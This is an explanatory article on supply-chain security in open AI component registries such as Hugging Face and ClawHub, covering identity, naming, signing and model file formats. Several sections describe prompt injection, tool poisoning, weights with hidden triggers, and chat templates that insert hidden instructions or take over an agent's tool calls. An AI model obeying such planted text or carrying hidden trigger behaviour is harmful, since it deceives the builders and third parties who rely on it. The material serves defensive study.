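# Trust and quality control in open marketplaces of AI components

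## What open AI marketplaces distribute and how a component can cause harm

An open AI marketplace is a public catalogue, or registry, of components for building AI systems. Some components are trained models, some are programs that connect a model to a mailbox or a database, and some are little more than written instructions for a task. A publisher is the account that adds a component to the registry, and a builder is the person or firm that combines components into a working system. Many registries are permissionless, meaning that anyone can publish without prior approval of the person or the component. The best-known registry for models is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that went viral in early 2026.

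A builder who uses a component from such a catalogue has to decide whose work to let into the system and how much access to give it. The answer depends on the kind of component, because installing a model has quite different effects from installing a set of instructions.

### What happens when a builder installs a component

A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training. The builder downloads these as files and loads them with a program on their machine. An adapter is a much smaller set of weights that changes the behaviour of one particular base model. A dataset holds examples for training or testing, so it affects a finished system mostly through the models trained on it. A hosted AI service runs the model on the provider's computers instead of the builder's. The builder sends text over the network and receives an answer, and the provider uses an access key to charge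 the use to the builder's account.

The remaining components serve agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, running commands or spending money. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent ("search the mailbox", "add a row") through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into six parts: a condition for activating it, the instructions, limits on where it applies, the tools it uses, a control flow and its intended effects. The agent first reads only a short summary of the skill, then loads the full text when a task seems to match. A plugin is a package for one particular application, and often bundles skills with tool servers.

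| Component | What the builder downloads | What runs, and where | What a model reads | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or adapter | Weights and settings | A loading program on the builder's machine | The conversation, in the layout that the model's chat template sets | The builder's computer account |
| Dataset | Examples | A training or testing program, usually the builder's | The examples | The builder's computer account |
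| Hosted AI service | No model files | A model on the provider's computers | Everything the builder sends | The builder's access key |
| Local MCP server | A program | That program, on the builder's machine | Tool descriptions and results | The builder's computer account, plus any passwords or tokens the builder supplies |
| Remote MCP server | Only an address | A program on the publisher's computers | Tool descriptions and results | The tokens the builder grants |
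| Skill | Text, sometimes scripts | Scripts, when the agent starts them | A summary, then the full text | Whatever the agent already holds |

Skills are the odd case in the last column. Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party*, their study of ClawHub, that the same skill text can have different powers on two machines, because those powers come from the agent that loads it. Badhe and colleagues propose that a skill may activate only if the tools it declares, *T*<sub>s</sub>, all lie within the tools that the current context permits, *T*<sub>s</sub> ⊆ *T*<sub>permitted</sub>. This rule requires publishers to declare what their skills use, which they hardly ever do on ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang ran a detector for privileged capabilities, such as running commands or reading credentials, over 64,324 readable skills. It found 153,986 signs of such capabilities, but only 450 came from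 the fields in which a publisher can declare one. The rest came from patterns in the running text. These patterns are weaker evidence than declarations, since a skill may mention a command that no agent ever runs, but reviewers have almost no other evidence.

### One assistant, five publishers

Suppose a small firm wants an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and prepares payments for a bookkeeper to approve. The builder takes five components from five publishers. A downloaded model on the office computer finds the invoices in the day's mail and copies the amounts and account numbers. A hosted model plans the work and decides which tool to call next. One MCP server runs on the office computer and gives the assistant access to the mailbox. Another, which its publisher runs remotely, reads and writes the firm's accounts. A skill contains instructions for matching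 an invoice to an order and a short script for comparing totals.

The publishers gain influence before any mail arrives. The mailbox server is an ordinary program, so its publisher's code runs under the office account as soon as the server starts. The downloaded model's publisher may also have code running there if the model's files are in a format that can run code when opened, such as the older pickle format. The hosted model, which makes the decisions, then receives text from three outside publishers in the two servers' tool descriptions and the skill's summary. A sentence in the accounting server's description can change how the agent uses the mailbox.

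When an invoice comes in, the downloaded model copies out an account number, and the firm depends on the model's training to get the digits right. The hosted model's provider sees the invoice and returns a plan. The agent loads the full skill, runs its script and sends the accounting server a request to enter a payment, using a token the firm issued. The accounting server's publisher sees the entry and can change how the server handles the next one without the builder downloading anything.

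The builder never gave the skill's publisher access to the mailbox, but the agent has that access and follows the skill. The main difficulty with a composite system, one made of components from several publishers, is that the permissions belong to the agent as a whole, and everyone whose text it reads can try to steer it, including the supplier who wrote the invoice. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model obeys text from an outside source as if its user had written it.

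### Five kinds of failure

Any of these components could harm the firm, and a check that catches one kind of failure can miss the others.

The earliest harm comes from code that runs when a model file is loaded, before anyone asks the model a question. This code has all the permissions of the person who opened the file. A builder can look for it by loading the file on an isolated machine and watching for new programs or network connections, which a file of numbers should not cause.

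Instructions hidden in text take effect when an agent reads them. The agent carries them out with its own tools, so a search for malicious code may find nothing. In one variant, tool poisoning, the attacker puts the instructions in a tool's description, where users rarely look. Reviewers can detect hidden instructions by reading the whole text or by comparing a log of the agent's actions with what the task required.

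Hidden behaviour in weights is harder to find. A publisher can train a model to work normally except when a certain phrase or situation comes up. The invoice model might copy every account number correctly apart from one supplier's. A format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and cannot run code, does not protect against this, because the fault is in the numbers. Ordinary tests reveal it only if they include the trigger.

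The provider of a hosted service can also advertise a large model but answer with a smaller or more heavily compressed one, which saves money on each request. The builder sees only text, and a single answer seldom reveals the substitution. Detecting it requires comparing many answers with those of the genuine model.

The last kind of failure is poor quality, which needs no ill intent. For example, the skill's instructions may be out of date, or the model may misread handwritten invoices. Carelessness can also create security problems. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 238,180 distinct skills and found 12 working credentials that publishers had left inside, where anyone could use them. The builder's best defence is to test the component on the firm's own past invoices, for which the correct answers are known. Such a test tends to catch frequent errors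 but miss deliberate ones.

### Why buyers can seldom judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, describes what happens to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad used car, but the argument also applies to AI services. Suppose 100 publishers each sell an invoice-reading service. Fifty of the services are good, each worth $100 a month to a buyer and costing its publisher $80 to run. The other fifty are worth $20 and cost $10. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = $60. At that price the good publishers lose $20 a month, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only bad services remain, the price drops to $20. The market has lost fifty trades, each of which would have made the buyer and seller $20 a month better off in total.

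Whether the market collapses depends on the share of services that are good. If that share is *q*, buyers will pay 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*) dollars, and the good publishers stay if this is at least $80, which means *q* ≥ 0.75. A registry that starts with half good and half bad services reaches that threshold by removing two-thirds of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Other prices would move the threshold, but there would often still be one. Review can therefore keep good publishers in the market without being perfect, but it may fail to keep them if it leaves *q* below the threshold.

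Most components are free, but the argument still applies to them. Builders spend time on a free component and take a risk by using it, and its publisher puts work into testing and maintaining it in the hope of gaining users, reputation or paying customers. Publishers have less reason to do this work carefully if nobody can see the care they take.

Unlike car buyers, builders can read code and skills before using them, but reading doesn't reveal everything. Badhe and colleagues rate skills as only partly verifiable before use, whereas a simple tool has a fixed specification to check against. Model weights can be inspected only as numbers, and a hosted service can change the day after a successful trial. If a component has hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered, even a year of satisfactory use is little evidence of its quality. Economists call goods whose quality stays uncertain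 after purchase "credence goods".

Most components also come with little evidence from other users. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times by the summer of 2026, and 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises a Hugging Face report. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. The concentration of downloads fits Akerlof's account, with builders falling back on names they know, but it would also arise if most repositories were experiments and copies that their owners never meant for anyone else.

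### Registries that host and registries that point

A registry's options for dealing with bad components depend partly on whether it holds the files. Hugging Face and ClawHub host what they distribute, so they can scan the exact files that builders will receive and can take them down. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, two other skill catalogues, only list skills stored in repositories elsewhere, mostly on the code-hosting site GitHub. Indexing takes little effort and gives wide coverage. Holzbauer and colleagues found that on 9 March 2026, Skills.sh listed 86,800 skills and SkillsDirectory 36,109, compared with 18,412 on ClawHub.

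The files an index links to can change or vanish after someone has checked them. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 listed skills that were no longer in the repositories their listings pointed to. An abandoned repository that a stranger can take over is more dangerous than a dead link, because the old listing then leads builders to the stranger's files. The researchers identified seven such repositories, affecting 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

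A host can remove a component, but it has to decide when to do so. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face took down a model in early October 2026 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, while others with similar marketing stayed up. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. These models may work as labeled for the builders who use them, with any harm falling on third parties, so a host cannot rely on checks that protect builders to decide what to do about them.

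### Size, growth and ownership

Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. 华尔街见闻 reports that there were 2.43 million at the start of the year and 2.96 million after seven months. Counting datasets and applications as well, the site gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to the news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), or roughly 6,600 a day. Checking each one for ten minutes, which is too short to learn much about a model, would occupy nearly 140 full-time reviewers, seven days a week.

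ClawHub is far smaller but grew faster. Xiong and Zhang put it at 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June. The June figure comes from a full crawl of the site. They reconstructed the March figure, partly from the creation dates of listings still visible in June, and it is hard to reconcile with Holzbauer and colleagues' figure of 18,412 for earlier that month. Rapid growth may explain some of the gap, since new listings peaked in March, but explaining all of it would require some 15,000 additions in under two weeks. The exact growth rate is therefore uncertain. By May, the rate of new listings had fallen to a fraction of its peak.

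On 3 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware. In October the US Justice Department was examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The sale had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* gives the first half of 2027 as the target, subject to regulatory approval. Nvidia and its rival AMD each put more than 200 new model repositories on the site in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. The sale would make one of the site's busiest publishers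 its owner, with an interest in how the site ranks and removes other people's work.

### Earlier stores with the same problems

Amazon's store for Alexa, its voice assistant, raised many of these questions years earlier. An Alexa "skill" was a voice application whose code usually ran on servers the developer controlled. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) collected 90,194 skills from seven national stores. They showed that a developer could publish under any company's name and could change the code behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. They also looked for developers who chose names similar to those of popular skills to attract the popular skills' users, but found no substantial abuse of that kind.

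With ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and retired the following year, a language model read each publisher's description and decided when to call the publisher's service. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, worked out how users, plugins and the platform could each attack the others, and searched OpenAI's store for plugins that made such attacks plausible. Some plugins asked for login details to the users' own servers. Others had descriptions containing instructions that could affect the conversation beyond the plugin's own task. The researchers presented these as examples of risk and did not accuse the developers of malice, which would have been hard to establish from a description alone.

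## Deciding who may publish and who owns a name

To prevent the impersonation that Amazon's Alexa store allowed, a registry has to decide what people must prove before they publish and which names that proof lets them use. Every extra requirement makes it harder for a banned publisher to return but also turns away some honest people.

A publisher's identity matters most where nobody reviews the components. OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin before admitting it to the store, whereas the major skill marketplaces require no security review, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. ClawHub is a partial exception because it now holds each release until it passes automated checks, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing* guide.

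### What a registry can ask for

| Option | What the publisher does | What it stops | What still gets through | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free anonymous account | Picks a name | Almost nothing | Banned publishers under new names, floods of accounts | Nobody |
| Minimum account age | Opens an account and waits | Quick returns after a ban | Anyone with spare accounts prepared in advance | Newcomers, for as long as the wait lasts |
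| Name tied to a GitHub account or domain | Logs in to GitHub, or adds a record to the domain | Publishing under a name that someone else controls | Lookalike names, stolen accounts, names that have changed hands | People who avoid GitHub and have no domain |
| Verified organisation | Proves control of a domain, sometimes with contact details | Casual impersonation of a company | A new organisation with a domain of its own | Individuals and informal projects |
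| Legal identity check | Shows official documents | Most returns after a ban | Borrowed or stolen documents, hijacked accounts | People without accepted documents, and people who need anonymity |

Waiting periods for new accounts offer less protection than they seem to, because an attacker can open a hundred accounts in advance and wait no longer than a student who opens one.

A "verified" badge may also mean less than builders assume. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that Hugging Face checked only whether an organisation controlled a web domain, and that 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%) had passed. With so few verified, a builder could conclude almost nothing from a missing badge. GitHub's *Applying for publisher verification for your organization* requires organisations that want to sell apps in its marketplace to have contact details, two-factor login and a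 verified domain, but an organisation can meet all of these conditions and still publish bad software.

Legal identity checks let a registry ban a person instead of an account. They also require it to store sensitive records, which can leak. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's API exposed the email address behind each publisher's GitHub account, although its website did not show it. Skills.sh asks publishers for nothing. It lists a skill once someone has installed it with the site's command-line tool while usage reporting is on, so there may be no publisher account to ban.

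Requiring a GitHub account or a domain is a sensible minimum for most registries. Most developers already have one, and the requirement prevents the most obvious impersonation. But it does little to stop people from coming back under a new name, because a second GitHub account is free.

### Why free identities undermine punishment

A ban only hurts a publisher if opening a new account takes money or effort. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that one ClawHub publisher had put the same malicious payload into most of its skills. Reusing a payload this way makes sense for someone who expects to lose the account and can easily open another.

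One person can also run many accounts to gain influence, for example by having them vouch for one another. This is called a Sybil attack. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that a network without a trusted authority cannot rule this out under realistic conditions. If members test each newcomer with a demanding computation, an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 newcomers. If the tests take place at different times, there is no limit, because the same machines can take them one after another. Vouching also fails, because if any three members can admit a newcomer, an attacker with three accounts can admit as many more as they like.

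A registry with an operator has a central authority, so Douceur's proof does not make Sybil attacks unavoidable there. But the operator must either check identities or rely on somebody who does. A registry that accepts GitHub logins relies on GitHub, so creating many publisher accounts is only as hard as creating many GitHub accounts. Douceur warned that this kind of protection can disappear when the outside system changes for unrelated reasons.

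*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies people who use one name after another. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 points and the victim loses 1, while two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can see what each name has done before. If newcomers replace one player in ten after each round, a player stays for ten rounds on average.

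If names are permanent, the other players can punish a cheater by cheating them in the next round. Cheating gains a player 1 point now (2 instead of 1) but loses them 2 points in the next round (−1 instead of 1) if they are still there. They have a 0.9 chance of still being there, so the expected loss is 1.8 points, which is more than the gain.

When new names are free, a cheat can escape the punishment by returning as a newcomer. If each new partner trusts newcomers, the cheat earns 2 points in every round instead of 1. Once enough players notice this, trusting newcomers becomes too risky for anyone.

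Friedman and Resnick's answer is that newcomers must "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers in a share *q* of their meetings, and newcomers cooperate anyway. In a large population, a newcomer meets an established player with probability 0.9 and then loses 2 points with probability *q*. An established player meets a newcomer with probability 0.1 and then gains an extra point with probability *q*. A player who keeps an old name can therefore expect 2 × 0.9*q* + 0.1*q* = 1.9*q* more points in the next round than one who starts again under a new name. Cheating gains 1 point now and loses 0.9 × 1.9*q* = 1.71*q* later, so the dues deter it if *q* is at least 1/1.71, or about 0.59. Honest newcomers are cheated too, which lowers the average payoff from 1 point a round to about 0.95.

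Charging dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would spare few honest newcomers, because in a large population someone cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does appreciably better than dues under these conditions. *The Evolution of Cooperation Under Cheap Pseudonyms* reaches a similar result with an evolutionary model, in which tit-for-tat cannot survive against players who change names unless new identities cost enough.

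An entry fee could replace the dues. In the example, a fee worth 1.11 points would be enough, since 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1. But people value money differently. If a given sum matters only a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones, the fee must be a hundred times higher to deter the rich players, which makes it worth 111 points to a poor player. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 points from the whole game, so they will stay away. A deposit that is returned after good conduct burdens publishers less, but it requires an authority to judge their conduct.

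A registry can restrict new publishers without charging a fee, by giving their components slower reviews, a smaller audience or fewer permissions. This should discourage spam and petty cheating. It is unlikely to stop someone whose first malicious component steals credentials valuable enough to outweigh any restrictions a new publisher could bear, and it has no effect on misconduct that nobody detects.

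Friedman and Resnick also proposed an option between anonymity and legal names, in which an intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them. A cryptographic method keeps the intermediary from seeing which pseudonym it has certified. A registry could then permanently ban someone without learning their name. The intermediary would still need some way to recognise each person, so people without documents might be left out.

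### How the MCP Registry assigns names

The official MCP Registry, a catalogue of MCP servers that is still in preview, uses GitHub accounts and domains. The Model Context Protocol documentation sets out the procedure:

1. The publisher chooses a name that matches their login. For the GitHub user alice this could be `io.github.alice/weather-server`. The owner of example.com can publish under `com.example`, the same domain in reverse.
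2. The publisher writes this name into the package that contains the server. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, it goes into a field called `mcpName`, as another page of the Model Context Protocol documentation shows.
3. The publisher proves control of the account or domain. With GitHub, the registry's command-line tool displays a code, which the publisher enters on a GitHub page. With a domain, the publisher creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. The public key goes into the domain's DNS records or into a file on its website, and the publisher logs in with a message signed by the private key.
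4. The publisher submits the server's description. The registry rejects it if the name does not match the login or if the package lacks the required name, according to the list of errors in Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart*.

The package check prevents people from listing someone else's package as their own. The registry allows only the owners of a GitHub organisation to publish under the organisation's name. Previously, any member could do so, and could overwrite the organisation's servers. The owners' access tokens remain a weak point because, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a token for an organisation can be used to publish or overwrite any server under its name.

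The procedure shows who currently controls an account or domain, but not whether the account belongs to the company a builder has in mind. If a domain lapses, a new owner can register it and provide the same proof.

### Lookalike, squatted and abandoned names

The simplest abuse is a name that resembles a well-known one. Researchers who compared 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with the 100 most downloaded found 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes. About 160 of these (10.4%) had suspicious and harmful features. The researchers also checked 127,011 organisations and found 302 with lookalike names, 4.8% of which showed clear malicious intent. A similar name is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but a registry that deleted every lookalike would mostly remove work with no sign of harm. The search will have missed imitations of models outside the top 100.

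Impostors don't always rely on misspelled names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that a malicious repository copied OpenAI's privacy filter under an organisation called Open-OSS. An attacker can also take a company's exact name if the company has not claimed it, as the security firm Protect AI describes in *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. Builders can guard against both tactics by following a link to the component from the company's own website instead of searching the registry.

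Scope squatting misuses the part of a package name that identifies the publisher. On ClawHub, a plugin named `@openclaw/whatsapp` should come from OpenClaw. In June 2026, Manifold Security found 23 plugins under `@openclaw/` and `@clawhub/` that belonged to 15 unrelated accounts, according to HEAL Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes*. All 23 ran code in the agent's environment, and some could make payments. OpenClaw's documentation already required the prefix to match the owner, but the registry had not reserved the official prefixes for every existing package, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*.

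ClawHub's scanner had passed 17 of the 23 plugins as clean. Manifold read the code and found nothing malicious in any of them, so the scanner may well have been right about their contents. But the plugins had misleading names, and their owners could have added harmful code in a later update. ClawHub removed the plugins from its listings within two days of Manifold's report.

ClawHub also opened a procedure for disputed names. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* allows claimants to cite their GitHub history, a domain, a trademark or control of the same name on another registry. Staff may then transfer the name, rename or hide the component, or refuse the claim. These disputes need human judgement, since two honest projects can have the same name. ClawHub bars publishers from labelling their skills with topics such as "official", "verified" or "trusted".

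Abandoned names are more dangerous, because existing systems may already depend on them. A Hugging Face model has a two-part name, the publisher's followed by the model's. In 2025, Unit 42 showed that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher's old name and upload a different model under the same two-part name. A program that loads the model by name will then fetch the new one.

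If the original publisher deleted its account, builders get an error until someone else registers the name. They may get no warning if the publisher first moved its models to another account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one until a stranger registers the old name. Builders then receive the stranger's model without seeing an error.

Unit 42's researchers registered abandoned publisher names on Hugging Face and uploaded models containing code that opened a connection back to the researchers. Two cloud services that offered Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, ran these models, which gave the researchers access to the environments where they ran. On Vertex AI, that environment was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects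 that referred to names a stranger could claim. Google now scans for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 sells security services, so it has an interest in reporting such risks, but it carried out these takeovers itself. A builder can check for the problem by looking up whether a model's publisher still exists and whether the model's address redirects.

Skill catalogues that only point to files have the same weakness. When GitHub users change their account name, someone else can take the old name and recreate a repository under it. GitHub retires the names of repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads, but the rest can be reused. Holzbauer and colleagues identified seven repositories that a stranger could have taken over this way. Skills.sh listed 77 of the affected skills and SkillsDirectory listed 44. Those on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads,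 although one had 2,032. The researchers registered and kept the old account names so that attackers couldn't take them. They worked by hand and checked only repositories with at least five stars, so more repositories may be vulnerable.

A registry could prevent most of this by never giving out a name twice. A publisher who returned after deleting an account would have to ask staff for the old name, which seems a minor inconvenience. Until registries do this, builders can request an exact version of a model by its commit hash, an identifier computed from the repository's contents and history. An impostor who recreates the repository cannot give different files the same hash, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. Builders can also keep their own copy of the model.

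### What a signature proves

A builder who has tested a component wants later downloads to contain the same files from the same publisher. The builder can check the files with a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Changing a single byte produces a different hash. If the firm with the invoice assistant records its model's hash after testing, it can refuse any file that does not match.

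The recorded hash must come from a source that an intruder can't alter. For newer plugin packages, the OpenClaw program compares the download with a hash that ClawHub supplies, according to OpenClaw's documentation. This check detects a damaged file, but not a file replaced by an intruder who can also replace the hash on ClawHub.

A digital signature connects the file to a publisher. The publisher's software computes it from the file's hash and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the private key. The builder still has to know whose key it is, and so depends on proof that ties the key to a domain, an account or a legal identity.

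Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets publishers sign their work without guarding a key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that names the account and expires within minutes. The signature goes into a public log, where the account's owner can look for signatures they did not make. The model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) covers models that consist of many files. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list, so a builder can detect changed, added or removed files.

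Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made, typically naming the source code and the automated process that produced it. It gives reviewers more confidence that the source they read matches the finished program. The record is harder to check for model weights, because few reviewers can afford to repeat the training.

ClawHub offers a related safeguard for plugins, called trusted publishing. A publisher links a package to one GitHub repository and one automated workflow, and ClawHub checks that a release comes from them. The publisher then doesn't need to store a long-lived ClawHub password in the repository, where a thief could find it. The first release and some later ones still require an ordinary login.

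A component can pass all these checks and still be malicious. The publisher may be dishonest, or may sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a hidden trigger. Some publishers become malicious only later, like the publisher of the email server postmark-mcp, who had a credible identity. Someone who takes over an abandoned GitHub name may also be able to produce a valid signature under that name, unless the builder's check covers the permanent number that GitHub gives each account. Signatures do show whether a file has changed and which account or key signed it. This makes it easier to punish a publisher, provided the publisher cannot readily switch to a new identity.

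Registries for agent components have been slow to adopt signing. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, based on ClawHub as of 31 May 2026, in which signing is the last step before publication. That step is marked as proposed and not yet implemented. In August, plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lacked even simpler protection. According to Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026), updates had no fixed version or hash, so a user who reinstalled a plugin received whatever was in its repository at that moment.

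## Accepting model files without running a stranger's code

A publisher with a verified name and a valid signature can still upload a model that runs code on the builder's computer. The registry has to decide which file formats to accept, and the builder how to open them. Safe formats exist for the weights, but a model usually comes with other files, some of which can run code or change the model's input.

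### Why opening a pickle can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object, such as a trained model, and restoring it later. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how Python carries them out:

1. The builder's program calls a loading function, such as `torch.load` in PyTorch, the main library for developing models.
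2. Python starts a small interpreter and gives it the instructions in the file, one after another.
3. Some instructions create simple things such as numbers and lists. Others name a Python function, which the interpreter imports.
4. A further instruction calls that function with arguments from the file, and the interpreter uses the result as part of the object.
5. When the instructions end, the builder's program receives the finished object.

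A library may need the function calls to turn stored numbers back into a tensor, the grid of numbers that a model calculates with. But whoever made the file chooses which functions to call, and some Python functions pass commands to the operating system. On the invoice firm's office computer, such a command could read the day's mail and any passwords stored for the mailbox server.

A model file can do damage even if it fails to load, because the interpreter runs the instructions that come before the error.

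Programmers have published warnings about pickle since 2011, but it remains common. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickles had more than 400 million downloads a month.

### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement. A safetensors file has a header that lists the tensors, followed by their numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a loader only has to copy numbers into memory. The loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors do not fill it exactly, as Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security project Malspark. This leaves no spare room at the end to hide a program.

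Safetensors protects only the files saved in that format. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle in the repository for users with older software. Kellas and colleagues also found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle holding the training settings, although the original developers had released the weights in safetensors. A builder should therefore check which file the program opens, and can delete the pickles before loading anything.

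### Python files and loader scripts

Hugging Face's `transformers` library contains the code for common model types. A publisher with a new design can put Python files in the repository and name them in the model's settings. If the builder loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads those files and runs them before it reads any weights. They run as an ordinary program under the builder's account, whatever format the weights are in.

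Many legitimate models need custom code. Researchers analysed around 45,000 repositories containing such code across five model-sharing platforms, so a registry that banned it would lose a good deal of legitimate work. The registry could instead ask publishers to get their code into a maintained library, where other people review it, but that takes time and suits popular designs better than experiments.

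Leaving the option off is sensible, but it only works if the library enforces the setting. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three flaws in `diffusers`, Hugging Face's library for image generators, let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), published less than two months earlier, describes another flaw that let malicious models run code. Builders who load unfamiliar models need current versions of these libraries, and preferably a machine with no passwords stored on it.

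A publisher can also tell people to run a script. The fake OpenAI privacy filter came with a `loader.py` that downloaded and ran a password-stealing program on Windows, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). No setting in a model library prevents this, because the user starts the program. A model in a standard format rarely needs its own launcher, so a request to run one is a reason to read the script before running it.

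### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one long text. Before each reply, a program builds that text using the model's chat template, which adds markers to show, for example, where the user's message begins. The template is written in Jinja, a small programming language for filling in text, and usually comes from whoever published the model.

A malicious template can attack the computer or the model. To attack the computer, it must escape from Jinja into Python, where it can run commands. The `transformers` library prevents this by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment. Runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, have no Python for the template to reach. Model servers that use Jinja without a sandbox have neither protection (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026).

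A template can attack the model just by adding text, which is its normal function. It can insert an instruction into every conversation, or only into those that contain a certain phrase. The user doesn't see this text in the chat window. If the model controls an agent, the instruction can direct the agent's tools. Sandboxing the template doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't require escaping the sandbox.

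At the invoice firm, a template could include an instruction for the downloaded model to give a different account number whenever an invoice names a certain supplier. The symptom would be the same as with a trigger hidden in the weights, and ordinary tests could miss it for the same reason. But the attacker doesn't need to train the model, and a reviewer can find the instruction by reading about a page of text or, more quickly, by comparing the template with the one the model's original developer published.

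Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* showed in July 2025 that templates can carry hidden instructions. The firm had told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, a month earlier. Both replied that they did not consider this a direct vulnerability and that users should vet their models, according to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*. Their position has some merit, because every template adds text and software cannot always tell a legitimate instruction from a harmful one. But few users can vet a template they never see, and a registry could at least display it and mark any difference from the original.

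Fogel and colleagues then tested the attack more broadly in 2026, using 18 models and four inference engines (the programs that run models), according to Düzgün. Some of the templates they tested stayed dormant until a trigger phrase appeared, and others took over an agent's tool calls. Testing several engines matters because each processes templates with its own code, so an attack that works in one might fail in another. These were laboratory tests with the researchers' own models, but attackers used the same pattern on Hugging Face later that year.

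### What a GGUF file can carry

The GGUF format packs everything needed to run a model into a single file. People mostly use it for compressed models, which can be 50–75% smaller than the originals and therefore run on ordinary computers. Loading a GGUF file does not normally execute code from it, so the format avoids pickle's main problem. But the file also contains the chat template, so anyone who copies the file to another site copies the template with the weights. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that most people who use these files have little idea what text their models receive.

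GGUF also lacks the exact size check that safetensors has. The header gives the position of each tensor, and runtimes read those parts and ignore the rest. An attacker can add a program after the last tensor without affecting how the model loads or answers. The program does nothing until something extracts and runs it, so an attacker might combine it with a template. A scanner can calculate where the last tensor should end and report anything beyond that point.

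### Forbidding, scanning or restricting pickles

A registry that forbids pickles removes the danger without having to decide whether any particular file is safe. But publishers must convert their models, and the ban also burdens users of libraries that save more than plain tensors, since conversion may require changes to the libraries themselves. A ban on existing files would also have affected nearly half of the popular repositories in the March 2025 count, although many of them also had a safetensors copy.

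Scanning lets a marketplace keep accepting every format. Hugging Face checks uploads with ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and with scanners made for pickles, and shows the results on the model's page. Its own tool, Picklescan, looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. But Python has a great many functions, and nobody has listed every dangerous one.

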